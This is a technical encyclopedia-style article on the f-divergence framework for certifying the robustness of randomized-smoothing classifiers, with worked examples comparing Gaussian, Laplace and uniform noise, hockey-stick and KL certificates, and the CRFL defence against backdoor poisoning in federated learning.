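# DeepMind's f-divergence framework for certifying smoothed classifiers

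## Randomized smoothing and the certificate of Cohen et al.

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* is a machine-learning paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. It gives a method for proving that small changes to the input do not change a classifier's output. Its authors, most of them then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, were Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jamie Hayes, Borja Balle, Zico Kolter, Chongli Qin, András György, Kai Xiao, Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli.

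*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved an exact guarantee for Gaussian noise and input changes measured in the l2 norm. Dvijotham and colleagues, who included Kolter, extended this work to arbitrary noise and other kinds of change by bounding f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are.

### Perturbations, norms and certificates

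An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person, because an attacker has made small, carefully chosen changes to the pixel values. These changes, together called an adversarial perturbation and usually written δ, can be measured with different norms. The l0 norm counts how many values changed, the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts 100 of them by 0.1 each, δ has an l0 norm of 100, an l1 norm of 10, an l2 norm of 1 and an l∞ norm of 0.1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 also gives an l2 norm of 1.

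Researchers have proposed many defences that seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate is a proof that the prediction at an input x is the same for every allowed perturbation of x. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size the proof covers, measured in a stated norm.

Most early certificates came from tracking, layer by layer, how a perturbed input could affect the network. This requires full access to the weights and a new analysis for each architecture. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact methods of this kind had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that no looser method had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

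Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing the network's internals. It starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and a probability distribution of noisy inputs around the input x, called the smoothing measure μ(x). Cohen et al. use a Gaussian centred on x with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to inputs drawn from μ(x). If x moves a little, the old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the frequency of each label can't change much. This argument depends only on the noise, so the base classifier can have any size or structure, and certifying it only requires querying it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the method therefore applies even to models available only through an API.

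### The theorem and why it holds

Let θa be a lower bound on the probability, under μ(x), that the base classifier gives the top label, and let θb be an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant for every perturbation with l2 norm below

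R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(θa) − Φ⁻¹(θb)).

For a fixed perturbation δ, the proof finds the base classifier that does worst when the noise is centred on x + δ, among all those consistent with θa and θb. This classifier gives the top label to the points that are common under μ(x) and rare under μ(x + δ), because these points lose the most probability when the noise shifts. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best possible test for telling two distributions apart. The test ranks all points by the ratio of their likelihoods under the two distributions and cuts the ranking at the required probability.

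For two Gaussians with the same σ, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. So the cut is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, and the worst base classifier is linear. After the shift, its probability of giving the top label is Φ(Φ⁻¹(θa) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm. By the same argument in the other direction, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(θb) + ‖δ‖/σ). The top label remains the most probable as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

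Suppose there are two labels, with θa = 0.9, θb = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.2816 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is its negative, so R = 0.25 × 2.563, or about 0.641. Under a perturbation of length 0.5, the top label keeps at least 61% of the vote. At length 0.641 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the top label is no longer guaranteed to win.

The certificate is tight, meaning that no other certificate using only θa and θb can give a radius larger than R. This is because the linear classifier in the argument satisfies both bounds, and a perturbation just longer than R flips its smoothed prediction. Tightness requires θa + θb ≤ 1, which is hardly a restriction. A particular neural network may well be more robust than R indicates, but showing this would take more information than two probabilities.

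### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Nobody can calculate exactly how often a neural network outputs each label under Gaussian noise, so Cohen et al. estimate it. Their procedure first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x to guess the top label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many receive that label. The Clopper–Pearson binomial confidence bound turns the count into θa, and the procedure sets θb to 1 − θa. This loses nothing when there are only two labels, but it can be pessimistic when there are a thousand, because the runner-up may have much less than all the remaining probability. If θa is at or below one half, the procedure abstains.

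For the running example, about 90,300 votes out of 100,000 would give θa = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.001, so for each input, the random noise used for certification has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a radius within which the smoothed prediction can change.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The first objection is a fair point about what "proof" ought to mean, but the second looks overstated, because in the running example, cutting the failure probability to one in a million with the same 100,000 samples lowers the radius by less than 0.01.

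Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if the base classifier gives the same label everywhere, so that its true radius is infinite, 100,000 samples certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, because the lower confidence bound on that label's probability stays below 1. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in the full ImageNet evaluation set takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without certifying is much faster, since 100 noisy copies of an image are usually enough.

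A second practical drawback is that, although the theorem holds for every base classifier, it yields a useful radius only if the classifier copes with noise much larger than the perturbations being certified against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length near 194, compared with a certified radius of 0.641. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that standard smoothing at that noise level certified 45.4% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 when the base classifier was trained on noisy images, but only 0.2% when it was trained on clean ones.

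### The ImageNet result and where it stands now

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at l2 radius 0.5, meaning that the smoothed classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. They measured this on 500 images, with σ = 0.25 and a ResNet-50 base classifier. Accuracy without requiring a certificate was 67%. Certified accuracy fell to 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3.

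*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74% at radius 0.5, up from 49%. The method cleans each noisy image with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, then passes the result to a strong classifier fine-tuned on badly denoised images. The theorem still applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. In the same comparison, two versions of an earlier diffusion method from Carlini and colleagues (2022) reached 62% and 68%. The test covered only 100 images, with 10,000 noisy samples each, so the six-point lead over the better version is uncertain. The gain over 49% is too large to be sampling error, and it came from better base classifiers under the same formula for R.

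*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) lets the noise level vary with the input and reports an 8.6% advantage on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Also in 2026, Lin and colleagues get 58.2% from a base classifier with no noise training and cut certification time from about two minutes per image to 11 seconds. They do this by replacing the noisy runs with an analytic approximation of the network's output distribution. Their confidence bound therefore covers samples from the approximation, which makes it a weaker kind of proof than Cohen and colleagues'.

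Cohen et al. wrote in 2019 that smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet, which is no longer true. *LipNeXt* scales a deterministic defence up to billion-parameter models, using networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. Smoothing still does better in some comparisons. At the small radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list 56.1% certified accuracy for smoothing and 35.0% for a deterministic method from 2023. However, the architectures differ, and smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the network per image, compared with one for the other method.

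### What a certificate leaves open

A certified prediction can be wrong. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that the certificate guarantees only that the output will not change within the radius, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, imagine an extreme case in which a classifier ignores its input and gives the same label everywhere with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy guards against this only partly, since the constant classifier still scores on every test image whose true class matches that label. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading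 certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an attack has happened, and that calling it a guarantee invites false confidence. In a benchmark, the experimenter knows that x is clean and what its true label is, but in deployment x may already have been attacked, and an attacked input can carry a valid certificate for the wrong label.

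That seems right, but the certificate still has some use. Suppose the defender knows that no attacker can move an input by more than 0.5, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of 0.641. The original input lies inside that radius, so it would have received the same label, and any attack failed to change it. Zargarbashi and colleagues define the use of certificates in this way, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the reasoning holds if the defender knows the attacker's limit. The dispute is over whether anyone outside a benchmark knows that limit.

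People using a certificate may not know which norm will bound the perturbation. An l2 certificate of radius 0.641 on an image with 150,000 values also covers l∞ perturbations, but only up to 0.641 divided by the square root of 150,000, or about 0.0017. That is less than half of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A slight rotation of the image can be a very large perturbation in any of these norms, yet barely noticeable to a person.

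### One proof for each kind of noise

Other perturbations need other certificates, and by 2019 there were several, each with its own derivation. Lecuyer and colleagues had introduced smoothing as a certified defence using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output of a randomized computation. They treated pixels roughly as the theory treats records, and obtained l2 guarantees from Gaussian noise and l1 guarantees from Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger l2 guarantee for Gaussian noise using the Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. Both l2 guarantees are loose, meaning the smoothed classifier is always more robust than they indicate. Cohen and colleagues found that their own radius was much larger than Lecuyer's and moderately larger than Li's.

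The differential-privacy certificate is also looser in practice. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* compares two models with nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. The Gaussian certificate covered 75.75% of test images at radius 0.05 and the differential-privacy certificate 51.65%. The second model used Laplace noise, so some of the gap may come from the noise rather than the proof.

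In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived guarantees for the l0 norm using discrete noise and tested them on images and molecules. They also showed that assuming more about the base classifier, for instance that it is a decision tree, can tighten these guarantees.

The Neyman–Pearson argument can in principle be run for every noise distribution and every set of perturbations, but it requires the full distribution of the likelihood ratio between μ(x) and μ(x + δ), and then the worst δ in the allowed set. Gaussian noise makes both easy to find, because the ratio varies along a single direction and only the length of δ matters. With Laplace noise, the ratio is a product of thousands of separate factors, and its distribution depends on how δ is spread over the coordinates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for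 Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the same obstacle for attacks that tamper with training data, where the approach works for simple noise but each change of noise or threat requires a laborious new derivation by hand.

Dvijotham and colleagues set out to replace these separate derivations with one procedure. It requires only a bound on how much an allowed perturbation can change the smoothing measure, as measured by f-divergence, rather than the whole likelihood ratio.

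## Certifying with f-divergences when only two probabilities are known

An attacker who perturbs the input x to x′ changes the smoothing measure from μ(x) to μ(x′), and can affect the vote only through this change. Limiting the perturbation therefore limits which distributions the attacker can choose. The prediction at x is safe if the top label wins under all of them.

Checking these distributions directly is hard because there are infinitely many and they do not form a convex set. For example, an even mixture of two Gaussians with different centres is not a Gaussian, so no attacker can produce it. Dvijotham and colleagues instead search a larger, simpler set called a divergence ball. The divergence bound τ is the largest f-divergence from μ(x) that any allowed perturbation can cause. The ball contains every distribution within divergence τ of μ(x), including ones no attacker could produce.

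The replacement is sound because the ball contains μ(x′) for every perturbed input x′ available to the attacker. If the top label wins under every distribution in the ball, it also wins under every μ(x′). The converse does not hold, since the top label may lose only under distributions that no perturbed input produces. The certified radius can therefore be smaller than the true robust radius, but not larger.

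Dvijotham and colleagues score each noisy input +1 if the base classifier gives it the top label, −1 if it gives a particular rival label, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the top label's share of the vote minus the rival's. If the lowest average over all distributions in the ball is at least zero, the rival cannot overtake the top label, though it could tie at exactly zero. Finding this lowest average is a convex optimization problem because the average is linear in the distribution and the ball is convex, so any local minimum is the global minimum.

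### How f-divergences measure distance

Take two distributions ν and ν′, and let u be the likelihood ratio dν′/dν, which is how many times more likely a point is under ν′ than under ν. The f-divergence of ν′ from ν is the average of f(u) under ν:

D_f(ν′‖ν) = E_ν[f(dν′/dν)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. If the distributions are identical, u is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. It can't be negative, because u always averages 1 under ν and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

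In the running example, the base classifier gives the top label to 90% of noisy inputs and the only other label to 10%. Suppose an attack brings the vote to 50:50. Then u is 5/9 for the top label and 5 for the other, and four common choices of f give the following distances.

| Divergence | f(u) | Distance from 90:10 to 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.400 |
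| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | u log u | 0.511 |
| Hockey-stick, β = 2 | max(u − 2, 0) | 0.300 |
| Hellinger, order 2 | u² − 1 | 1.778 |

Total variation is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. KL divergence is the average of the natural log of u under ν′. For a threshold β ≥ 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the most by which an event's probability under ν′ can exceed β times its probability under ν. At β = 1, it equals total variation. Its name comes from the graph of f, which is flat up to β and then rises in a straight line.

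Rényi divergence is an increasing function of an f-divergence, though not strictly an f-divergence itself. If H is the Hellinger divergence of order α, with f(u) = (u^α − 1)/(α − 1), then the Rényi divergence of order α is log(1 + (α − 1)H)/(α − 1). In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log 2.778, or about 1.022. A bound on either divergence converts into a bound on the other, so the framework can use Rényi divergences too. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence.

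Rényi divergences, including KL, add up over independent coordinates. If the noise on each of an image's 150,000 values is independent, the divergence between two smoothing measures is a sum of 150,000 one-dimensional terms, each usually easy to calculate. Total variation and hockey-stick divergences don't add up this way.

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example changes the KL divergence from 0.511 to 0.368. The framework always measures the divergence of the attacked distribution from the clean one, so it averages f(u) under μ(x).

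### Why three outcomes are enough

The divergence ball contains too many distributions over whole images to search, but the data-processing inequality makes the problem smaller. If the same procedure processes samples from two distributions, the f-divergence between the outputs is never larger than between the inputs, because processing can remove information about which distribution a sample came from but can't add any. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this property of Rényi divergences to certify any neural network by analysing only the noise.

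Here, the procedure runs the base classifier on a noisy input and records whether the result is the top label, the runner-up or anything else. In the worst case the bounds permit, these outcomes have probabilities θ = (θa, θb, 1 − θa − θb) under μ(x). Under another distribution in the ball, they have probabilities ζ = (ζa, ζb, ζc). By the data-processing inequality, ζ must lie within divergence τ of θ.

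Conversely, every ζ within divergence τ of θ corresponds to some distribution in the ball. To construct it, start with μ(x) and multiply the probability of each noisy input by ζa/θa if it gets the top label, by ζb/θb if it gets the runner-up, and by the matching ratio for the third outcome otherwise. The divergence of the result from μ(x) is exactly D_f(ζ‖θ). Reducing the images to three outcomes therefore adds no looseness beyond what the ball already introduced.

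This is the basis of the information-limited theorem, which Evan Rose and Alina Oprea restate in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. To apply it, solve the following problem:

minimise ζa − ζb, subject to ζa + ζb + ζc = 1, all three non-negative, and D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ.

The certificate holds if the minimum is at least zero. If the minimum is negative, the top label changes for some base classifier consistent with θa and θb under some distribution in the ball, so no certificate can be proved from these two probabilities and this ball alone. Because θb is an upper bound for every rival label, a single calculation covers all of them. Users can also limit several divergences at once, which can only shrink the set of distributions the certificate must cover. A companion theorem uses the base classifier's whole distribution of scores instead of the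 two probabilities.

For KL divergence the problem has an exact solution. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, a paper on protecting jointly trained models from tampering, derived it directly, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues had treated KL as a special case of their Rényi result. The certificate holds when

τ ≤ −log(1 − (√θa − √θb)²).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence from θ to the nearest tie, where a tie is a distribution with ζa = ζb. In the nearest tie, ζa and ζb are both proportional to √(θaθb), and the third outcome's probability is proportional to its original value. The divergence of this tie from θ is −log(2√(θaθb) + 1 − θa − θb), which can be rearranged into the right-hand side.

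With θa = 0.9 and θb = 0.1, there is no third outcome, so the only possible tie is 50:50 and the limit is 0.511, as in the table. If a separate estimate capped the runner-up's probability at 0.02, with other labels sharing the rest, the nearest tie would give the two leading labels 38.5% each, and the limit would rise to 1.055.

### From a divergence bound to a radius

To certify an input, a user chooses the noise and the set of allowed perturbations, bounds τ for that combination, estimates θa and θb by sampling, and solves the three-outcome problem. The noise and the perturbation set enter the last step only through τ, so the same code for that step works for images, audio or anything else the base classifier accepts.

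For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a shift of δᵢ in one coordinate adds δᵢ²/2σ² to the KL divergence, for a total of ‖δ‖²/2σ². Setting this total equal to 0.511 gives a certified l2 radius of about 1.01σ, or 0.505 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.641 for the same probabilities and noise.

The shortfall comes from distributions in the ball that no attacker can produce. Of those that tie the vote, the one with the lowest KL divergence, 0.511, multiplies the probability of every noisy input with the top label by 5/9 and of every other input by 5. An attacker can only move the whole Gaussian to a new centre. By Cohen and colleagues' argument, this can't tie the vote until the shift reaches 1.28σ, where the KL divergence is 0.821. At σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.55 has a KL divergence between these two values, so the KL certificate does not cover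 it, although the top label would keep at least 57% of the vote.

Other Rényi orders do slightly better. Li and colleagues' earlier guarantee rests on a limit for each order α, which Zheng and colleagues restate. The formula is the KL one with a different average of θa and θb in place of √(θaθb):

−log(1 − θa − θb + 2m), where m = ((θa^(1−α) + θb^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)).

For Gaussian noise, the Rényi divergence of order α is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), so a higher order raises the divergence as well as the limit it is compared with. In the running example, the best order is close to 1.5 and gives a radius of 0.516, a small improvement on 0.505. Searching over orders takes almost no compute once θa and θb are known. In *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, Hayes (2020), who also co-wrote the framework paper, extended Li and colleagues' work by studying how the choice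 of divergence changes the guarantee.

### Changing the noise or the norm

Laplace noise of scale b has a density that falls off in proportion to exp(−|z|/b) in each coordinate. If a perturbation moves one coordinate by t times b, it adds t + exp(−t) − 1 to the KL divergence. This function curves upwards, so an attacker with a fixed l1 budget ε causes the most divergence by spending all of it on one coordinate. The bound is then

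τ = ε/b + exp(−ε/b) − 1,

and setting it equal to 0.511 gives a certified l1 radius of about 1.21b.

With an l2 budget, the attacker's best strategy reverses, and spreading the perturbation evenly over all the coordinates causes the most divergence. For an image with many values, the total divergence approaches ε²/2b² from below, so the l2 radius is at least 1.01b. The framework reduces the work, since only the bound on τ had to change, but finding that bound still took an argument about the worst perturbation.

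KL divergence gives no certificate for uniform noise, which adds to each value a number drawn evenly from −γ to γ. Any shift makes some noisy inputs possible that were impossible before, so the KL divergence is infinite, but total variation stays finite. It equals 1 minus the fraction of the original noise box that the shifted box overlaps, and it is at most ε/(2γ) for an l1 budget ε of up to 2γ. An attack with total variation τ can move at most τ of the vote from the top label to the runner-up, so the certificate holds when τ ≤ (θa − θb)/2. In the running example, the limit is 0.4 and the l1 radius is 0.8γ.

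The table below compares these radii at θa = 0.9 and θb = 0.1. The last column scales each noise to a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate.

| Noise | Norm | Divergence | Certified radius | Radius at standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | l2 | KL | 1.01σ | 0.505 |
| Laplace | l1 | KL | 1.21b | 0.429 |
| Laplace | l2 | KL | 1.01b | 0.357 |
| Uniform | l1 | Total variation | 0.8γ | 0.693 |

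Gaussian noise does better than Laplace noise here, even for l1 perturbations, where Laplace looks like the natural choice. A perturbation's l2 norm is never larger than its l1 norm, so the Gaussian radius of 0.505 also holds in l1. With KL certificates, Laplace noise overtakes the Gaussian only when θa exceeds about 0.99. Uniform noise beats both at θa = 0.9. Rose and Oprea cite a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues with similar experimental results, in which uniform noise was best for l1 and Gaussian noise was best for l2 and l∞. The table assumes that θa is 0.9 under every kind of noise, which may not hold for a real network.

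Inputs can also be discrete. Suppose each pixel in an image is black or white and the noise flips it with probability 0.4. Each pixel the attacker changes adds 0.081 to the KL divergence, so a limit of 0.511 covers any six changed pixels. The same three-outcome problem therefore gives an l0 guarantee, although the base classifier would have to recognise images with 40% of their pixels flipped.

### Adding noise to a model's parameters

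The theorem does not require x to be an image. According to AIhub, smoothing in general applies to arbitrary functions and, with the right noise, to any kind of corruption of their inputs. The input can also be a model's trained parameters, with the test image held fixed.

Xie and colleagues used this idea in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy locally and sends its changes to a central server, which combines them. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by training on examples that carry a small pattern and a false label, then scaling up its changes so that they outweigh the other clients' changes. The finished model behaves normally except on inputs that contain the pattern.

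In every round of CRFL, the server limits the norm of the combined parameters. In all but the last round, it then adds Gaussian noise before sending them back. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and classifies each test input by their vote. It can reuse these copies for every input, whereas ordinary smoothing needs fresh noise each time. The smoothing measure is a Gaussian centred on the parameters, so the KL limit has the same formula in θa and θb as for images.

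The server's model may be poisoned, so Xie and colleagues measure θa and θb on that model and certify that a model trained without the backdoor would have given the same label. The certified radius is the largest l2 norm the backdoor pattern can have for this guarantee to hold.

Bounding τ takes most of the work. Xie and colleagues first bound how far a backdoor of a given size can move the shared parameters in the round of the attack. This bound depends on the share of poisoned examples, the number of attackers, how much they scale their changes and the weight the server gives them. The Gaussian formula then converts the distance into a KL divergence. In each later round, the clients train on clean data, and by the data-processing inequality the divergence can't grow. Because the server limits the norm of the parameters to ρ and adds noise of level σ, each such round multiplies the divergence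 by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1.

This bound requires a convex, smooth loss function and assumes that all the attackers act in the same round. The experiments therefore used logistic regression, a single-layer model, on handwritten characters and loan records. These restrictions come entirely from the bound on τ, since the information-limited theorem applies to any model.

In the experiments, stronger attacks reduced the certified radius, and more clients increased it by diluting the attackers' influence. Giving suspicious updates less weight produced much larger radii than plain averaging. Certified accuracy dropped to zero beyond a critical radius in every setting. The number of noisy copies helps explain this. At an error tolerance of 0.001, the confidence bound gives θa = 0.941 and θb = 0.059 even when all 1,000 copies agree, which caps the KL limit at 0.754.

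In theory, the radius grows to infinity as the number of clean rounds increases, because each round multiplies the divergence by a factor below 1. Xie and colleagues found that the largest certified radius did not increase with more rounds, and attributed this to numerical error in computing Φ. The formula alone explains much of this. If ρ is five times σ, the factor is so close to 1 that it takes about 1.7 million rounds to reduce the bound on the divergence to 37% of its starting value.

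## When the framework matches Cohen et al. and when it is looser

In the running example, the KL certificate gives an l2 radius of 0.505, while Cohen and colleagues get 0.641 from the same two probabilities. The framework can close this gap by using hockey-stick divergences. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, with the right thresholds, these divergences give the best certificate that θa and θb allow.

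### The hockey-stick theorem

Let H(β) be the divergence bound for the hockey-stick divergence with threshold β, plus 1 − β if β is below 1.

By the definition of that divergence, a set of noisy inputs with probability p before the attack has at most βp + H(β) afterwards. The noisy inputs that miss the top label start with probability at most 1 − θa, and those that get the runner-up start with at most θb. After the attack, the top label's lead over the runner-up is therefore at least

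1 − [βa(1 − θa) + H(βa)] − [βbθb + H(βb)].

This holds for any thresholds βa and βb, so the user picks the pair that makes the expression largest. If that maximum is at least zero, the certificate holds.

The thresholds play the same role as the cut-off in a Neyman–Pearson test. The bound βp + H(β) is an equality for the set of all noisy inputs that the attack makes more than β times likelier. If βa is chosen so that this set has probability exactly 1 − θa, a base classifier attains the bound by assigning the top label to every input outside the set and to none inside it. This is the worst-case classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof. The runner-up needs a second threshold because its probability may be less than 1 − θa, which moves its cut-off to a higher likelihood ratio.

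For a single perturbation, this argument proves that the certificate is tight under any noise. Rose and Oprea restate the theorem for any set of perturbations, but claiming tightness for every set is slightly too strong. Suppose an attacker can either make 10% of noisy inputs three times as likely or make 40% of them 1.5 times as likely, with the rest becoming uniformly less likely in each case. With two labels and θa = 0.69, either attack leaves the top label at least 53% of the vote. The theorem uses the worse attack at each threshold separately, so it guarantees only 49%. The certificate is still tight for a whole set when one perturbation is the worst at every threshold. Gaussian noise meets this condition because only the l2 length of the perturbation matters.

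### Recovering the Gaussian radius

When Gaussian noise shifts by r standard deviations, the hockey-stick divergence for β ≥ 1 is

Φ(r/2 − (log β)/r) − βΦ(−r/2 − (log β)/r).

The running example has only two labels, so both thresholds are the same, and the best value is β ≈ 2.27. The other label's share of noisy inputs is 10% before the attack and at most 0.227 + H(β) after it. This bound stays below one half until H(β) reaches 0.273, which takes a shift of 1.28σ. At σ = 0.5 that shift is 0.641, exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius.

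If a separate estimate caps the runner-up's probability at 0.02, the two labels have different best thresholds, about 2.11 for the top label and 7.65 for the runner-up. The radius grows to 0.834, again equal to Cohen et al.'s. KL divergence gives a radius of 0.726 from the same numbers.

The next table compares the divergences for θa = 0.9, θb = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

| Divergence | Certified l2 radius |
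|---|---|
| KL | 0.505 |
| Rényi, best single order (about 1.5) | 0.516 |
| Total variation (hockey-stick, β = 1) | 0.524 |
| Hockey-stick, β = 4 | 0.553 |
| Hockey-stick, β = 2 | 0.638 |
| Hockey-stick, β = 2.27 | 0.641 |

A rough guess at β does well, since β = 2 loses less than 1% of the radius. Using many Rényi orders together doesn't help here, because with two labels the certificate depends only on how far the vote can move towards 50:50, and the strictest single order sets that limit.

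The gap arises because KL counts changes in probability that don't affect the vote. Every f-divergence is a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences over all thresholds, and KL gives threshold β the weight 1/β. Only one threshold matters for the vote in the running example, but a Gaussian shift moves probability at all of them. The distribution that ties the vote with the smallest KL divergence makes no noisy input more than five times as likely as before, so its hockey-stick divergence at β = 5 is zero. A Gaussian shift of 1.28σ has a hockey-stick divergence of 0.125 there, which adds to its KL divergence even though it doesn't affect which class wins.

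Hayes observed that total variation nearly matches Cohen and colleagues' radius when θa is close to one half, and falls behind as θa grows. This happens because total variation fixes the threshold β at 1, while the best β grows with θa. At θa = 0.6 the best β is about 1.03, so total variation is almost ideal. At θa = 0.99 the best β is about 15, and total variation gives only 1.32σ, compared with 1.80σ for KL and 2.33σ for the tight certificate. Total variation can't certify more than 1.35σ even when the base classifier is perfectly consistent.

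### Laplace noise and l1 perturbations

For two labels and Laplace noise of scale b, the tight l1 radius is −b log(2(1 − θa)). At θa = 0.9 this is about 1.61b, a third larger than the 1.21b obtained with the KL divergence.

The proof is unusually simple in this case. Shifting the noise by t times b makes any noisy input at most e^t times as likely. To change the prediction, an attacker must raise the other label's share of the vote from 10% to 50%, a factor of five, so t must be at least log 5, or about 1.61. The best threshold is therefore β = 5. The radius can't be larger, because the base classifier might give the other label whenever one coordinate of the noisy input exceeds its original value by more than 1.61b. This happens 10% of the time without an attack, and 50% of the time once the attacker shifts that coordinate by 1.61b.

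Unlike in the Gaussian case, Rényi divergences can get very close to the tight radius:

| Divergence | Certified l1 radius |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.02b |
| KL | 1.21b |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.42b |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.60b |
| Hockey-stick, β = 5 | 1.61b |

Very high orders depend almost entirely on the largest likelihood ratio, which here is exactly what decides the vote.

A loose certificate can also lead someone to choose the wrong noise. For l1 perturbations and equal standard deviations, Laplace noise does better than Gaussian noise once θa reaches about 0.95 with tight certificates, but only once it reaches 0.99 with KL certificates.

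### Yang et al.'s criticism

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, accepted that the framework can equal the Neyman–Pearson certificate in the limit, but wrote that in practice its radii "are too loose" for non-Gaussian noise. They pointed to Laplace models trained in the same way that certified more with the tight formula. In an appendix, they attributed the looseness to Dvijotham and colleagues using hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian noise, because these divergences were hard to compute for other noise.

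The criticism seems to describe the 2020 results fairly. For Laplace noise and l1 perturbations, though, a high Rényi order would have removed nearly all of the looseness within the same framework, and the calculation takes only one line.

Yang and colleagues proposed two replacements. Their level set method calculates the Neyman–Pearson certificate exactly by slicing the noise distribution into surfaces of equal density. It works when those surfaces are very symmetric, such as spheres or cubes, and it produces a lookup table of radii. Their differential method covers more kinds of noise and often gives a formula. It finds g(p), the fastest rate at which a set of probability p can gain probability as the noise begins to shift, and then adds up the distance needed to go from 1 − θa to one half:

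R = ∫ dp / g(p), from p = 1 − θa to p = 1/2.

For Laplace noise and l1 perturbations, g(p) is p/b, so the integral is b log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61b again. The differential method is exact for infinitesimal shifts but only sometimes exact for larger ones. Still, on inputs with as many dimensions as an image, the two methods gave almost identical radii where both applied.

They compared kinds of noise under these certificates, using the same number of samples and failure probability as Cohen and colleagues. For each l1 radius, they kept the best result over a range of noise levels. The table gives their 2020 certified accuracies, in per cent, for base classifiers trained simply on noisy images.

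| Data and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 18 |

Stability training, which makes the base classifier's predictions more consistent under noise, raised the ImageNet figures for uniform noise to 60% at radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 4. Even radius 4 allows only a small change to a photograph, such as changing four of its 150,000 values from 0 to 1.

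Both rows for each dataset use tight radii, so loose proofs don't explain the advantage of uniform noise. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the noise distribution. They proved that, for inputs the smoothed classifier only just gets right, the best noise has surfaces of equal density shaped like a Wulff crystal, the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. For l1 perturbations that shape is a cube, and uniform noise is spread over a cube.

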